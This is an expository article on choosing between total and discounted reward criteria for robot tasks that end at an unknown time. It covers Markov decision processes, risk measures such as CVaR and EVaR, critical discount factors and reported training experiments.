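# Total reward or discounted reward for robots and other tasks that end at an unknown time

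## Tasks that end at an unknown time, and ways to add up their rewards

Sequential decision-making is the study of how to choose a series of actions when each action changes the situation for the next. A robot crossing a room to fetch a cup faces this kind of problem, as does a doctor adjusting a treatment from visit to visit. The usual approach in planning and in reinforcement learning (the branch of machine learning in which a system improves its behaviour by trial and error) is to give each step a number, called the reward, and look for the behaviour that earns the most. Because a run of the task produces many rewards at different times, the designer also needs an optimality criterion, a rule that combines them into a single score.

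Two rules for adding up rewards are common for robot tasks. The total reward criterion counts every reward in full, however late it comes. The discounted criterion multiplies each reward by a factor that shrinks with time. The choice between them is awkward because most robot tasks have a finite duration, as Carpin, Chow and Pavone observe in *Risk Aversion in Finite Markov Decision Processes Using Total Cost Criteria* (2016), but usually nobody knows that duration in advance, since a gripper, for example, may need two attempts or forty.

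### A stuck latch as a Markov decision process

The standard model for these problems is the Markov decision process (MDP). In the form given in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, a set of lecture notes by Grand-Clément (2026), it has five parts: a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, a probability for each possible next state given the current state and action, a reward for each such move, and a distribution over starting states. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. Boutilier, Dean and Hanks (2011), in *Decision-Theoretic Planning*, a survey that first appeared in 1999, point out that this is a property of the model, not of the system it describes. If a robot's motor weakens as it heats up, the designer can restore the property by adding the motor's temperature to the state, though this increases the number of states.

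Most of what follows uses the example of a robot at a door with a stuck latch. Each try at the latch brings a reward of −0.2 and succeeds with probability 0.1. If the try fails, the latch is as stuck as before and the robot can try again. In the simplest version, opening the door brings no bonus, so the only rewards are the −0.2 for each try.

To represent a finished task, the designer also adds a sink state, which the process never leaves and which yields zero reward. The process then formally runs forever, but no step after the latch opens adds any reward. This lets the designer model a task that stops as an endless one, without specifying when it stops.

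The number of tries follows a geometric distribution, so the chance that the latch opens on the nth try is 0.9^(n−1) × 0.1. The average is 10 tries, but the spread is wide. The latch is still stuck after 10 tries in about 35% of runs, after 20 in about 12%, and after 50 in about 0.5%. The return, which is the reward accumulated over one run, is therefore random. It is −0.2 if the latch opens on the first try, −2 if it opens on the tenth, and −10 if it opens on the fiftieth.

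### Policies, and what they may depend on

A policy is the rule by which the robot picks its actions. The latch problem alone offers no choice of action, so suppose the robot must first drive across the building to the door, where it can either try the latch or call a person. A stationary policy depends only on the current state, so the robot could try the latch whenever it is stuck. A Markov policy may also depend on the time step, so the robot could try until step 50 of the job and then call. A history-dependent policy may depend on everything that has happened so far, so the robot could call as soon as the drive and the tries have together reduced the total reward by more than 3. Every stationary policy is also a Markov policy, and every Markov policy is a special case of a history-dependent one, so allowing a wider class can't lower the best achievable score.

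Stationary policies are easier for an engineer to check and for a robot to follow than Markov or history-dependent ones. For a robot with 20 states and 5 actions, a stationary policy that names one action per state is a list of 20 entries. A person can check every entry in a few minutes, and the robot needs only its current state to follow the policy. A Markov policy needs 20 entries for every time step, so in a task of unknown length the list has no known end. The robot must also track the time since the task began. A history-dependent policy needs an entry for each history, and there are up to 2 × 10²¹ histories after just ten steps. In practice, a running summary such as the cost so far can often replace the full history, but adding the summary to the state makes the state space larger.

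Grand-Clément also distinguishes deterministic policies from randomised ones, which choose the action at random each time the process visits a state. A partly random decision is hard to defend to, for example, a clinician who has to carry it out. Stationary deterministic policies are the easiest to implement, and much of the theory of MDPs is about when a designer can search only among them without losing anything.

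### Four ways to score a policy

In the formulas below, rₜ is the reward at step t, counting from 0, and E is the average over all possible runs under a given policy.

| Criterion | Quantity to maximise | What the designer must know about the task's length |
|---|---|---|
| Finite-horizon | E[r₀ + r₁ + …], stopping after T steps | The number of steps T, before the task starts |
| Discounted | E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …], with γ at least 0 and below 1 | Nothing, but the designer must pick γ |
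| Total reward | The limit, as T grows, of E[r₀ + r₁ + …] over T steps | Not the length, but that the rewards eventually stop or die away |
| Average reward | The limit, as T grows, of that same sum divided by T | That the task goes on indefinitely |

The finite-horizon criterion is the simplest, and it suits a task that ends at a known time. The latch task has no natural horizon T, so whatever value the designer chooses, some runs will still be going at time T.

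Without a fixed number of steps, the sum of rewards may not converge. *Infinite-Horizon Problems* (LaValle, 2020) works with costs instead of rewards and shows that the accumulated cost tends to infinity if nothing ever terminates the task. It gives two models that keep the value finite. One is discounting, which bounds the sum by a geometric series. If no single reward exceeds 1 in size and the discount factor γ is 0.9, the discounted sum cannot exceed 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. The discount factor also determines how far ahead the robot looks. With γ at 0.9, a reward at step 10 counts for about 35% of its undiscounted value, and one at step 50 for about 0.5%.

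The other remedy is to divide the total reward by the number of steps. This works well for a machine that runs indefinitely but badly for one that finishes, because a finite total divided by an ever larger number of steps goes to zero. Every policy that opens the latch, however wasteful, has a long-run average reward of exactly zero.

The total reward criterion adds up the rewards without discounting and relies on the task ending to keep the sum finite. For the latch, it gives a mean return of −2, from an average of ten tries at −0.2 each. Under a policy that changes with time, the partial sums may oscillate without approaching a limit, so *Risk-averse Total-reward MDPs with ERM and EVaR* (Su, Grand-Clément and Petrik, 2024) uses the lower limit, which is the lowest value the sums keep returning to.

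### An unknown end and no end at all

The designer cannot name T in two kinds of task, which are easily confused. In the first, the task never ends. Boutilier and colleagues give the example of an office robot whose duties include bringing the user's mail. Mail arrives at each step with probability 0.2, so there will always be another delivery to make, and no state counts as done. In the second, every run ends, but after a number of steps that varies and cannot be known in advance. Boutilier and colleagues note that these problems are called "indefinite-horizon". The latch task is of this second kind. The number of tries has no upper bound, as the 0.5% of runs that take more than fifty suggest, but the probability that a run never ends is zero.

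An MDP is transient if, under every stationary policy, the expected number of visits to each state other than the sink is finite. For the latch, the expected number of visits to "stuck" is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. An MDP with finitely many states is transient exactly when every stationary policy reaches the sink with probability 1. If the robot can reach the sink from every state under a policy, the shortest route from each state takes at most n steps, where n is the number of states, and the robot follows it with at least some fixed positive probability p. The chance that the task is still running is therefore at most 1 − p after n steps, at most (1 − p)² after 2n steps, and so on. These bounds shrink geometrically, so the expected duration is at most n/p.

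The definition covers every policy, including ones that make no sense to follow. Suppose the robot at the latch has a second action, waiting, which gives a reward of −0.05 and changes nothing. The policy "always wait" never reaches the sink, so the MDP is no longer transient.

The stochastic shortest path problem, an older and slightly wider formulation, allows for this. The aim is to reach a destination at the least expected total cost when chance affects where each move leads. Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis, in *An Analysis of Stochastic Shortest Path Problems*, call a stationary policy proper if it reaches the destination with probability 1 from every starting point. They require that at least one proper policy exist and that every improper one have infinite cost from some starting point. Waiting forever at 0.05 a step has infinite cost, so the latch with a waiting action qualifies. Every transient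 MDP also qualifies, since it has no improper policies. The case where waiting has zero cost belongs with the conditions under which the total is finite. Earlier writers had studied much the same problem under the names of pursuit, first passage and "transient programming".

### Risk: more than the mean

As defined in the table, all four criteria are risk-neutral, meaning that they depend only on the mean return and not on how far single runs stray from it. Carpin and colleagues point out that a robot minimising the expected length of its path will tend to travel close to obstacles, because the shortest way round a corner hugs it, so a modest deviation ends in a collision that wrecks the robot. A risk-averse objective replaces the mean with a risk measure, a number that also falls when returns spread out or when the bad ones get worse.

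Four of these measures recur in the literature on total reward. A single gamble shows how they differ. Its return X is +10 with probability 0.9 and −10 with probability 0.1, so its mean is 8. Throughout, larger values are better and a smaller α means more caution. Papers that work with losses reverse the signs, and some use α for what is 1 − α here.

The entropic risk measure (ERM) has a parameter β above zero and is equal to

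−(1/β) log E[exp(−βX)].

The exponential gives bad outcomes more weight in the average, and the logarithm brings the result back to the scale of rewards. ERM approaches the mean as β approaches zero and the worst possible outcome as β grows without limit. At β = 0.1, the average of exp(−0.1X) is 0.9 × 0.368 + 0.1 × 2.718, or 0.603. The natural logarithm of that is −0.506, so the ERM of the gamble is about 5.06.

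ERM is mathematically convenient, but it depends awkwardly on the units of reward. Suppose someone restates the gamble in units a tenth of the size, so that the stakes become +100 and −100, but leaves β at 0.1. The value becomes about −77, instead of the 50.6 one would expect from the change of units. To keep the same attitude to risk, the designer has to divide β by ten too, so one can't tell how cautious a β of 0.1 is without knowing the size of the rewards.

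Value at risk (VaR) is easier to explain. It is the α-quantile of the return, so at α = 0.1, roughly nine runs in ten do at least that well. Its weakness is that it doesn't depend on how bad the remaining runs are. At α = 0.5 the VaR of the gamble is 10, and it would still be 10 if the loss were a thousand.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) addresses this by taking the mean of the worst α fraction of outcomes. At α = 0.5 the worst half of the gamble consists of the whole 0.1 of probability on −10 and another 0.4 from the +10 side, so CVaR is (0.1 × −10 + 0.4 × 10)/0.5 = 6. An equivalent formula, which avoids having to cut an outcome in two, is the largest value over all numbers s of

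s − (1/α) E[max(s − X, 0)].

Here the best s is 10, and the formula gives 10 − 2 × 0.1 × 20, again 6.

Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four properties that a sound measure should have and called a measure with all of them coherent. In terms of rewards: a return that is at least as good in every case scores at least as high, a sure bonus raises the score by its own amount, doubling the stakes doubles the score, and pooling two gambles never scores worse than the two scores added together. ERM breaks the rule about doubling. VaR breaks the one about pooling. Take two independent gambles that each win 1 with probability 0.96 and lose 100 otherwise. At α = 0.05 each has a VaR of 1, but the chance of at least one loss in the pair is almost 8%, and the VaR of the pair is −99. CVaR is coherent. (A summary table in Su and colleagues marks VaR as coherent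 too, which looks like a slip; Su's own dissertation, *Efficient Algorithms for Mitigating Uncertainty and Risk in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), has it right.)

The risk measures so far apply once, to the return of the whole run. A nested risk measure applies anew at each step, to the value of the next state, and this can change the answer a good deal. Suppose the same gamble plays out in two stages. A fair coin first decides between a safe state, where the return is sure to be +10, and a dangerous state, where it is −10 with probability 0.2 and +10 otherwise. The overall odds are as before, and plain CVaR at α = 0.5 still gives 6. Nested CVaR at the same α gives 2, because it values the dangerous state at 2 and then takes the worse half of the first stage, which is that state. *RASR* (2022) describes the nested approach as typically too conservative, and Su finds nested CVaR both inaccurate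 as an approximation to CVaR and hard to interpret. The nested approach is attractive because it is easy to compute step by step.

### How close EVaR comes to CVaR

The entropic value at risk (EVaR) is an attempt to keep the mathematics of ERM and to replace β with a probability level. For a given α it is the largest value, over all β above zero, of

ERM of X at β, plus (log α)/β.

Since log α is negative, the added term is a penalty. The penalty shrinks as β grows, but ERM also falls, so the best β is usually neither very small nor very large. For the gamble at α = 0.5, it is near 0.126, where ERM is about 3.95 and the penalty about 5.50, giving an EVaR of about −1.55. EVaR is coherent, and it avoids ERM's problem with units because the best β changes with the scale of the rewards.

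Su and colleagues recommend EVaR partly because it "closely approximates CVaR and VaR at the same risk level", a claim Su repeats. On this gamble at α = 0.5, however, EVaR is −1.55, CVaR is 6 and VaR is 10. The theory guarantees only that EVaR never exceeds CVaR and that CVaR never exceeds VaR. The survey *Risk-Aware Robotics* (2024) gives the same order for losses, with the signs reversed. According to *EVaR-Optimal Arm Identification in Bandits* (Ahmadipour and Garivier, 2025), EVaR is the tightest bound of the Chernoff type. This makes it the best bound available from exponential averages like the one inside ERM, but it can still be loose.

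Ahmadipour and Garivier also describe the two measures in a way that explains the gap. Each equals the lowest mean return an adversary can produce by changing the probabilities of the outcomes, and they differ in how much change they allow. Under CVaR, the adversary may multiply the probability of any outcome by at most 1/α. At α = 0.5, that raises the chance of losing from 0.1 to 0.2, and the mean drops to 6. EVaR instead limits the relative entropy between the new probabilities and the old, a measure of how different the two distributions are overall, to at most −log α, here 0.69. Because this limit doesn't cap any single outcome, the adversary can raise the chance of losing to about 0.58.

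How much this matters depends on the level α and the shape of the return distribution. For this gamble, EVaR and CVaR are both −10 at any α of 0.1 or below, and both equal the mean at α = 1. They diverge quickly above 0.1, and at α = 0.2 CVaR is 0 while EVaR is about −7.3. The approximation is better for normally distributed returns. At α = 0.05, CVaR is then 2.06 standard deviations below the mean and EVaR is 2.45 below.

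EVaR is more cautious than CVaR, so a policy whose EVaR meets a safety threshold also has a CVaR that meets it. This makes EVaR convenient for certifying a policy, but maximising it can lead to a different choice of policy than maximising CVaR. Offered the gamble or a sure return of zero, a robot that maximises CVaR at α = 0.5 takes the gamble, while one that maximises EVaR at the same level turns it down.

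## The case for counting later rewards in full

Carpin and colleagues argue briefly for using total reward in robotics. They say the length of most robot tasks is unknown in advance, so the designer can't fix a finite horizon. They also consider a discounted infinite horizon ill suited, because the task does not go on forever and "the cost shall not be exponentially discounted over time". That leaves the undiscounted cost that builds up until the mission stops. They "postulate" that this is the most appropriate criterion for numerous robotic applications, and offer reasons but no proof.

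The two reasons differ in strength. A designer who doesn't know how long a task will take can still pick a horizon so long that almost every run ends before it. After 100 tries, for example, the latch is still stuck in about 0.003% of runs. Carpin and colleagues themselves compute a policy by replacing the task with one that stops after d steps, and they bound the resulting error by a quantity that shrinks geometrically as d grows. For the latch, their bound on the error in the CVaR of the worst tenth of runs is below 0.01 once d reaches 157. A finite horizon is therefore possible when the duration is unknown, though it is awkward because the designer has one more number to choose and the policy may change from step to step.

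The case against discounting depends more on the second reason, because a designer can discount the rewards of a task of any length, including one that ends. The choice should depend on whether a loss matters less when it comes later. A joule that the robot draws from its battery at step 500 drains it as much as one drawn at step 5, and a scratch on the door costs the same to repair whenever it happens. Su writes that a discounted objective is unsuitable "because the rewards received later are no less important". Su concludes that total reward "can be a better alternative" for many robotic applications, a milder claim than that of Carpin and colleagues. It is also easier to defend, because a designer can check it for each task. The claim is true of battery charge and scratches, but not of delivering food that spoils on the way, since the food is worth less the later it arrives.

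### Desire or necessity

The same complaint appeared in reinforcement learning two decades before the robotics paper. *A Reinforcement Learning Method for Maximizing Undiscounted Rewards* (Schwartz, 1993) asked whether researchers discount "out of desire or necessity?" and argued that it was not out of desire. A companion paper, *Thinking Locally to Act Globally* (Schwartz, 1993), supports this by observing that when researchers graphed how well their systems learned, they mostly plotted cumulative or average reward, without a discount. If the person who built the system judges it by the undiscounted total, the discount is a means of training and not part of what that person wants.

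Schwartz also gave a toy problem in which one action clearly earns more reward in the long term, but the other has the higher discounted return for any γ below about 0.998. Even a γ high enough to rank the actions correctly can make learning harder, in two ways. The first, which Schwartz called "indifference", is that good and bad sequences of actions have nearly equal discounted returns. At γ = 0.999, for instance, a wasted step lowers the value of a single distant reward by only 0.1%, a difference that noise in learning can easily mask. The second, "ramping", happens when rewards are positive on average. With a reward of 1 at every step and γ = 0.999, the learner's estimates have to climb from zero to 1,000, and during the climb their errors can hide the differences between actions.

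Schwartz was mainly concerned with tasks that go on indefinitely, and proposed maximising the average reward instead. Mahadevan's *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning* (1996) likewise recommended average reward over discounting for cyclical tasks. Neither proposal helps much with a latch that opens once. But Schwartz allowed the undiscounted sum in special cases, such as when all rewards are sure to be zero after a finite period. The latch task is close to this case, because its rewards stop with probability 1, though at no fixed time.

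### One package or two

A delivery robot can deliver either one package after 10 steps or two after 100, and then its task ends. The only reward is 1 for each package delivered. Under total reward, the robot takes the longer trip, which scores 2 instead of 1. Under discounting, the short trip is worth γ¹⁰ and the long one 2γ¹⁰⁰. These are equal when γ⁹⁰ = 1/2, or γ ≈ 0.9923, and for any lower γ the robot takes the short trip. At γ = 0.99, a common choice, the short trip scores 0.90 and the long one 0.73.

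Whether this is a mistake depends on what the robot could do with the time it saves. If it could go straight out again, ten short trips would fit into the same 100 steps and bring ten packages. The total reward criterion would also favour short trips if the designer modelled the whole shift rather than one trip. The example counts against discounting only if the work is over after one trip and nobody minds the wait.

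Choosing γ is also difficult because its meaning depends on how often the robot acts. At γ = 0.99, a reward loses half its weight in 69 steps, which is 6.9 seconds for a controller that picks an action 10 times a second and 0.69 seconds for one that picks 100 times a second.

With a fixed γ, changing the length of a time step can change the robot's decision even though the job is the same. At γ = 0.995 the robot takes the long trip, which scores 1.21 against 0.95 for the short one. Suppose an engineer installs a controller that runs ten times as fast, so that the trips last 100 and 1,000 steps but take the same number of seconds. If γ stays at 0.995, the short trip now scores 0.61 and the long one 0.013, so the robot switches to the short trip. With total reward the scores are still 1 and 2.

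The engineer can prevent the switch by fixing the discount per second and recalculating the discount per step. If the robot goes from 10 to 100 actions a second, a γ of 0.99 becomes 0.99 to the power 0.1, or about 0.999. The dependence on control rate is therefore avoidable and doesn't refute the case for discounting. But it makes 0.99 hard to defend as a default, because the same γ discounts later rewards by a different amount per second on robots with different control rates.

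### Charging for time

The most natural objection to total reward is that it gives the robot no reason to hurry. The thesis *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) raises this objection for tasks in which the agent earns a reward for reaching a goal. The agent receives the same amount however long it takes, unless a discount lowers the return with each wasted step.

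Total reward can still favor faster trips if the designer subtracts a penalty c at each step. The delivery robot then earns 1 − 10c for the 10-step trip with one package and 2 − 100c for the 100-step trip with two, so the long trip is better as long as c is below 1/90 of a package. The designer still has to choose c and rescale it when the control rate changes, but can work it out from the cost of the electricity the robot uses or the wages of the person waiting for it.

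The per-step penalty is the same whatever the robot is carrying, whereas under a discount, a delay reduces the return in proportion to the rewards still to come. At γ = 0.99, a one-step delay loses about a hundredth of a package's worth of reward when the robot has one package to deliver, and about one package's worth when it has a hundred.

When the rewards still to come are negative, discounting favors delay. In the latch example, each try has a reward of −0.2 and each step of waiting has a reward of −0.05. The discounted reward is −0.2/(1 − 0.9γ) for trying until the latch opens and −0.05/(1 − γ) for waiting forever. At γ = 0.9 these are −1.05 and −0.5, so the robot waits at the door forever. It tries the latch only when γ is above about 0.968. Under total reward the robot tries the latch, because the total for waiting forever is negative infinity. The thesis is right about goals that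 bring a positive reward, but when a task's rewards are all negative, discounting can encourage delay.

Schwartz had three objections to setting a time penalty by hand. It gives a negative reward to actions with a neutral outcome, which is unintuitive; it makes extra work for the researcher; and it requires advance knowledge of both the task and the best policy for it. The third objection is serious for a robot that works without end, because the right penalty for a step is the reward the robot could have earned in that time, which depends on how well it could be working. Schwartz's algorithm estimates that penalty as it learns. The objection has less force for a task that ends, because the penalty then mostly reflects the expense of running the robot and the inconvenience of keeping someone waiting, and the designer can estimate both before learning starts.

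Reinforcement learning of language models is similar. A model writes its answer one token (a word or part of one) at a time, the answer's length isn't fixed in advance, and often the only reward is a grade at the end. Such training often uses γ = 1. With γ = 0.99 per token, the grade for a 1,000-token answer would be discounted to about 0.004% of its full value at the first token. The objection about speed applies here too, since a grade for correctness alone doesn't reward brevity, but a developer who wants shorter answers can subtract a penalty for length.

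### Putting the time left into the state

A defender of finite horizons can give Carpin and colleagues another answer. Finite horizons are awkward because the best action may depend on how much time is left. But the designer can include the remaining time in the state, and a policy that depends only on this larger state is stationary. Tessler and Mannor (2020) do this in *Reward Tweaking* for a simulated robot whose runs last at most 1,000 steps, giving the learner the fraction of time remaining as an extra input.

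An extra input for time adds little computation to a neural network, although the network must also learn how the value of each situation changes as time runs out. A policy stored as a table needs a separate entry for each situation at each time step, so a table of 20 entries grows to 20,000 if a run can last 1,000 steps.

The method also needs a known horizon, which the latch task lacks. The robot can't use elapsed time instead, because the latch will take another ten tries on average no matter how many the robot has already made. Some endings do have a measurable cause, such as a battery running down, and then the state should include the battery's charge. This improves the model but doesn't settle whether to use total or discounted reward.

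Many simulated benchmarks have a time limit only because the experimenter imposed one. Tessler and Mannor build on a learning algorithm called TD3. They report that its original code treats a run that hits the limit as though the task continued, but scores the policy on its total reward over 1,000 steps. They say this works well on the standard simulated control tasks, but they doubt that it would work in general, or that a designer always knows whether a time limit ended a run.

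### How close to 1 the discount must be

Someone who wants the total but prefers to work with a discount can choose a γ close to 1. Tessler and Mannor build on a result they trace to David Blackwell's 1962 work. A task with a fixed horizon has a critical discount factor, and any policy that is optimal for a γ above it is also optimal for the total. In their smallest example, the choice is between a reward of 0.5 twice in a row and a reward of 0 followed by 2. The discounted values are 0.5 + 0.5γ and 2γ, which are equal at the critical factor of 1/3. For the two delivery trips, the critical factor is about 0.9923.

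They also test a grid in which each step carries a penalty of 1, except in a puddle in the middle, where the penalty is 0.5. The robot has to cross to the right-hand wall, where the penalties stop. The best possible total is −6.5. When the discount factor is below about 0.7, the learner stays in the puddle and ends with −11, much like the robot that waits at the latch.

Yin, Wen and colleagues (2024) argue in *Bridging the Gap between Total and Discounted Return Maximization in Reinforcement Learning* that raising γ can fail altogether when a task contains loops. In their example, a robot can leave from the first state by way of a second, with a reward of −1 for each of the two moves. It can also circle between the two states, with a reward of −1 on the way out and γ on the way back. Circling forever has a discounted return of −1 and leaving has −1 − γ, so the loop has the higher discounted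 return however close γ is to 1. Leaving is better by total reward, because its total is −2, while the loop loses 1 − γ on every lap without end.

The example works only because the reward for coming back is γ itself, so the task changes each time the designer adjusts the discount. If the reward is fixed at 0.9, the robot leaves for any γ above about 0.966. Loops can push the critical factor close to 1, which is a real difficulty, but this example doesn't show that they can eliminate the critical factor.

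Yin and colleagues also prove an upper bound on how much total reward a learner can lose by training on the discounted objective. One term of the bound is proportional to 1 − γ and to the length of the longest possible run, and it doesn't shrink however well the learner does at its discounted task. This explains why a given γ is riskier in longer tasks, but an upper bound doesn't prove that a loss occurs. For the latch, a run can take any number of tries, so the bound is infinite at every γ below 1 and gives no guidance.

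The choice between total and discounted return makes no difference in some tasks, such as finding the shortest path through a fixed maze. If nothing is random, every step brings the same reward and the end is worth zero, then both returns depend only on the length of the run, so they rank policies identically at every γ.

This agreement can fail when the length of a route is random. Suppose each step gives a reward of −1, one route always takes 10 steps, and another takes either 1 step or 20 with equal probability. The first route is shorter on average, at 10 steps against 10.5. At γ = 0.9, however, the second has the higher expected discounted reward, −4.9 against −6.5, because discounting removes most of the penalty for the 20-step runs.

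### What happened when researchers trained with different discounts

The experiments with neural networks date from 2020 to 2024, so they are evidence about the algorithms of that period. They support the criticism of discounting more strongly than they support training without discounting.

Jarboui and Akakzia (2022), in *Delayed Geometric Discounts*, built mazes with a smaller reward as a decoy. In one, the best exit is worth 1, another is worth 0.9, and a corridor carries a penalty of 1. At γ = 0.99, 11 steps of delay reduce a reward's value by more than a tenth, so a learner that starts much nearer to the decoy should take it. They replaced the usual discount with weights that rise at first and then fall. In the simplest version, with both discount factors at 0.99, a reward counts most if it arrives around step 99. Over 25 runs in the mazes, moderately delayed weights earned more reward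 on average than the ordinary discount, though training became unstable with longer delays.

In five simulated robot tasks, Jarboui and Akakzia found that their method collected reward faster than soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm with an ordinary discount. Their results show that the ordinary discount can give later rewards too little weight, but the experiments did not test total reward, which weights early and late rewards equally.

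Yin and colleagues kept the discount but adjusted the rewards in recorded runs so that a run with a higher total also has a higher discounted return. They switched to this method halfway through training on two versions of a lunar-landing task and two simulated walking or hopping robots, with five repetitions each. At γ = 0.97, it improved performance on all four tasks. In the landing tasks, however, it performed only about as well as ordinary training at γ = 0.99, so raising the discount factor would have helped about as much.

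The method looks more useful for long tasks. With runs of up to 8,000 steps, ordinary training did poorly at γ = 0.999. Yin and colleagues attribute this to the network's difficulty fitting discounted returns above 1,000. Their method at γ = 0.99 did better than ordinary training at either 0.99 or 0.999.

Tessler and Mannor's main experiment shows the trade-off most clearly. They trained a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper at eight values of γ and scored every policy on its undiscounted total over 1,000 steps. They also tried a remedy they call reward tweaking, in which the robot trains on a substitute reward. During training, the system compares pairs of past runs and adjusts the substitute until the run with the higher real total also has the higher discounted return.

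When the horizon is known, a suitable substitute reward always exists in theory, because the designer could cancel the discount by dividing the reward at step t by γ to the power t. At γ = 0.99, though, this would multiply a reward at step 1,000 by about 23,000. The learned substitute is meant to rank runs in the same order with more manageable numbers.

| γ in training | Ordinary reward, mean total | Learned substitute, mean total |
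|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 414 ± 63 | 801 ± 510 |
| 0.95 | 523 ± 66 | 970 ± 253 |
| 0.97 | 678 ± 6 | 2266 ± 730 |
| 0.98 | 1912 ± 654 | 2996 ± 617 |
| 0.985 | 2656 ± 369 | 3097 ± 454 |
| 0.99 | 3190 ± 246 | 3405 ± 141 |
| 0.995 | 3120 ± 106 | 3161 ± 73 |
| 1 | 1474 ± 608 | 1331 ± 31 |

The figures after the ± are standard deviations over five training runs. Ordinary training gets steadily worse as γ falls below 0.99, and at γ = 0.97 the robot earns about a fifth of what it earns at 0.99. Critics of discounting would expect this loss. But training with no discount, the same objective the experimenters used for scoring, earned less than half of the best result.

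Tessler and Mannor place the start of the instability at a discount factor just above 0.99. Their results don't support a boundary that precise, because the means at 0.99 and 0.995 are well within the spread of the runs, and they tested no values between 0.995 and 1. Reward tweaking helps most at low discount factors and doesn't help with the failure at 1. The experiment also had a known horizon and included the remaining time in the state, so it doesn't show how either objective would perform on a task that ends at an unknown time.

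*Challenges to Solving Combinatorially Hard Long-Horizon Deep RL Tasks* (2022) reported a similar result with proximal policy optimisation, another widely used algorithm. It tested γ at 0.99, 0.9975 and 1 on three reasoning tasks of up to 2,000 steps. Training with a discount did better, even though the undiscounted total was both the stated goal and the measure of success. On Schwartz's question, these experiments therefore favour necessity, at least for the algorithms used.

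## The case for discounting

Easier training is only one reason to discount. An owner may prefer rewards that come sooner, a discount simplifies the computation of values, and some accounts of rational choice lead to discounting. These reasons are independent, so an objection to one does not refute the others.

Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, distinguish two discount factors. The evaluation factor is part of the task and defines how good a policy is. The guidance factor is a setting of the planning algorithm that the designer can choose freely. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, call a discount "artificial" when it is part of the solution method rather than the environment. A designer who wants total reward has an evaluation factor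 of 1 but can use any guidance factor that helps. An argument for discounting is therefore an argument against total reward as an objective only if it concerns the evaluation factor.

### When the owner prefers rewards sooner

The clearest case for discounting is money, because an owner who can earn interest would rather have a payment now than the same payment next year. Dewanto and Gallagher give (1 − γ)/γ as the interest rate per step that a discount factor γ implies, which is about 1% at γ = 0.99. If a robot acts ten times a second, a reward one minute away then loses 99.8% of its value, far more than any actual interest rate could explain. For the same robot, interest of 5% a year implies a γ of about 0.99999999985, which lowers the value of a reward an hour away by less than 0.001%.

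Interest matters more when steps are long. If the owner of a fleet decides each month which robots to repair and which to replace, an interest rate of 5% a year gives a γ of about 0.996, and a saving ten years away counts for 61% of its face value. Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, notes that Richard Bellman's 1957 study of MDPs arose from a similar problem of when to replace equipment.

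Some goods lose value much faster than money does. The office robot in Boutilier and colleagues' example also fetches coffee on request, and the user would like it soon. But a fixed discount may not fit such a preference. A time penalty fits the wait for coffee better. A hot meal may be fine for twenty minutes and worthless after an hour, so a designer would do better to include its age in the state. Dewanto and Gallagher also count a constant risk of an outside shutdown as a reason to discount, but that risk concerns how the task ends, not what the owner wants.

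A discount very close to 1 can also break ties. Dewanto and Gallagher give an example in which two policies both collect a total of 2 before the task ends, so total reward ranks them equally, but discounting favours the one that collects it earlier. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the same effect. In its worked example, two policies always reach the right answer, one in fewer steps on average, and a third is right only some of the time. When γ is close enough to 1, the best policy is the shorter of the two that are always right. A reward of 1 at step τ has a discounted value of γ raised to the power τ, which is roughly 1 − (1 − γ)τ for such a γ. The discount therefore acts like a tiny penalty per step, which a designer could add to the total reward instead.

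If the owner does have a preference of the right shape and size, the discount belongs in the evaluation factor.

### Why a discount makes values easy to compute

A standard way to plan is to start with a guess V(s) for the value of each state and improve all the guesses in repeated sweeps. Each sweep applies the Bellman operator B, which replaces the guess for a state with the best available sum of the next reward and the discounted average value of the next state:

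(BV)(s) = max over actions a of [r(s,a) + γ Σ p(s′|s,a) V(s′)].

Suppose two tables of guesses, V and W, differ by at most d in any state. For any one action, the reward r(s,a) is the same under both tables, so it cancels. The averages over next states differ by at most d, because an average of differences can't exceed the largest of them. Multiplying by γ reduces this gap to at most γd. Since every action's score under V is within γd of its score under W, the highest scores are also within γd of each other. After one sweep, the two tables therefore differ by at most γd, which makes B a contraction.

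Only one table can therefore stay unchanged under a sweep, because a sweep would have to bring two such tables closer together without changing either. That table holds the optimal values, and every starting guess converges to it. After k sweeps, the error is at most γ^k times the initial error. This bound falls to 1% of the initial error after about 44 sweeps at γ = 0.9, 458 at γ = 0.99, and 4,600 at γ = 0.999.

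A discount also keeps every policy's value finite, because a geometric series bounds the sum of discounted rewards. At γ = 0.99, waiting forever at the latch has a value of −5 instead of negative infinity. The planner can ignore the distant future, because with rewards of at most 1, everything after the first 917 steps adds less than 0.01 to a policy's value.

These guarantees hold whether or not the task ends, which Dewanto and Gallagher count among the advantages of discounting. While a robot is still learning, the transition probabilities are unknown, so its designer may be unable to check that every policy reaches the sink. Without a discount, the equation for the values can have many solutions. If the reward for waiting at the latch were zero, the undiscounted equation would be V = max(−0.2 + 0.9V, V), and every V of −2 or more would satisfy it.

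But a task that is sure to end doesn't need a discount for convergence. When trying is the only action at the latch, the undiscounted sweep is V ← −0.2 + 0.9V. Each sweep multiplies the error by 0.9 because the latch opens with probability 0.1. The error falls to 1% of its initial value in 44 sweeps, and adding a discount of 0.99 reduces that only to 40. More generally, the undiscounted operator shrinks errors whenever every stationary policy ends the task, though the largest error may take several sweeps to begin falling.

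Discounting saves much more computation in long tasks, but it also changes the answer in those tasks. Suppose the latch opens with probability 0.001 per try. Getting within 1% of the final value takes about 4,600 sweeps without a discount and about 417 with γ = 0.99. But the final value is −200 without the discount and about −18 with it. If the robot could instead call a person for a reward of −50, calling would maximize total reward, while the discounted plan would be to keep trying. Saving computation justifies a guidance factor below 1 only when the resulting policy still earns a high total reward.

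### Learning from limited data

A guidance discount also limits the effect of noise. Suppose every reward carries independent noise with a variance of 1. Over 1,000 steps, the noise in an undiscounted return has a variance of 1,000. At γ = 0.99 the variance is about 50, because later rewards and their noise count for less. The learner loses information about distant rewards, but if its data are poor, the lower noise may help more than the lost information hurts.

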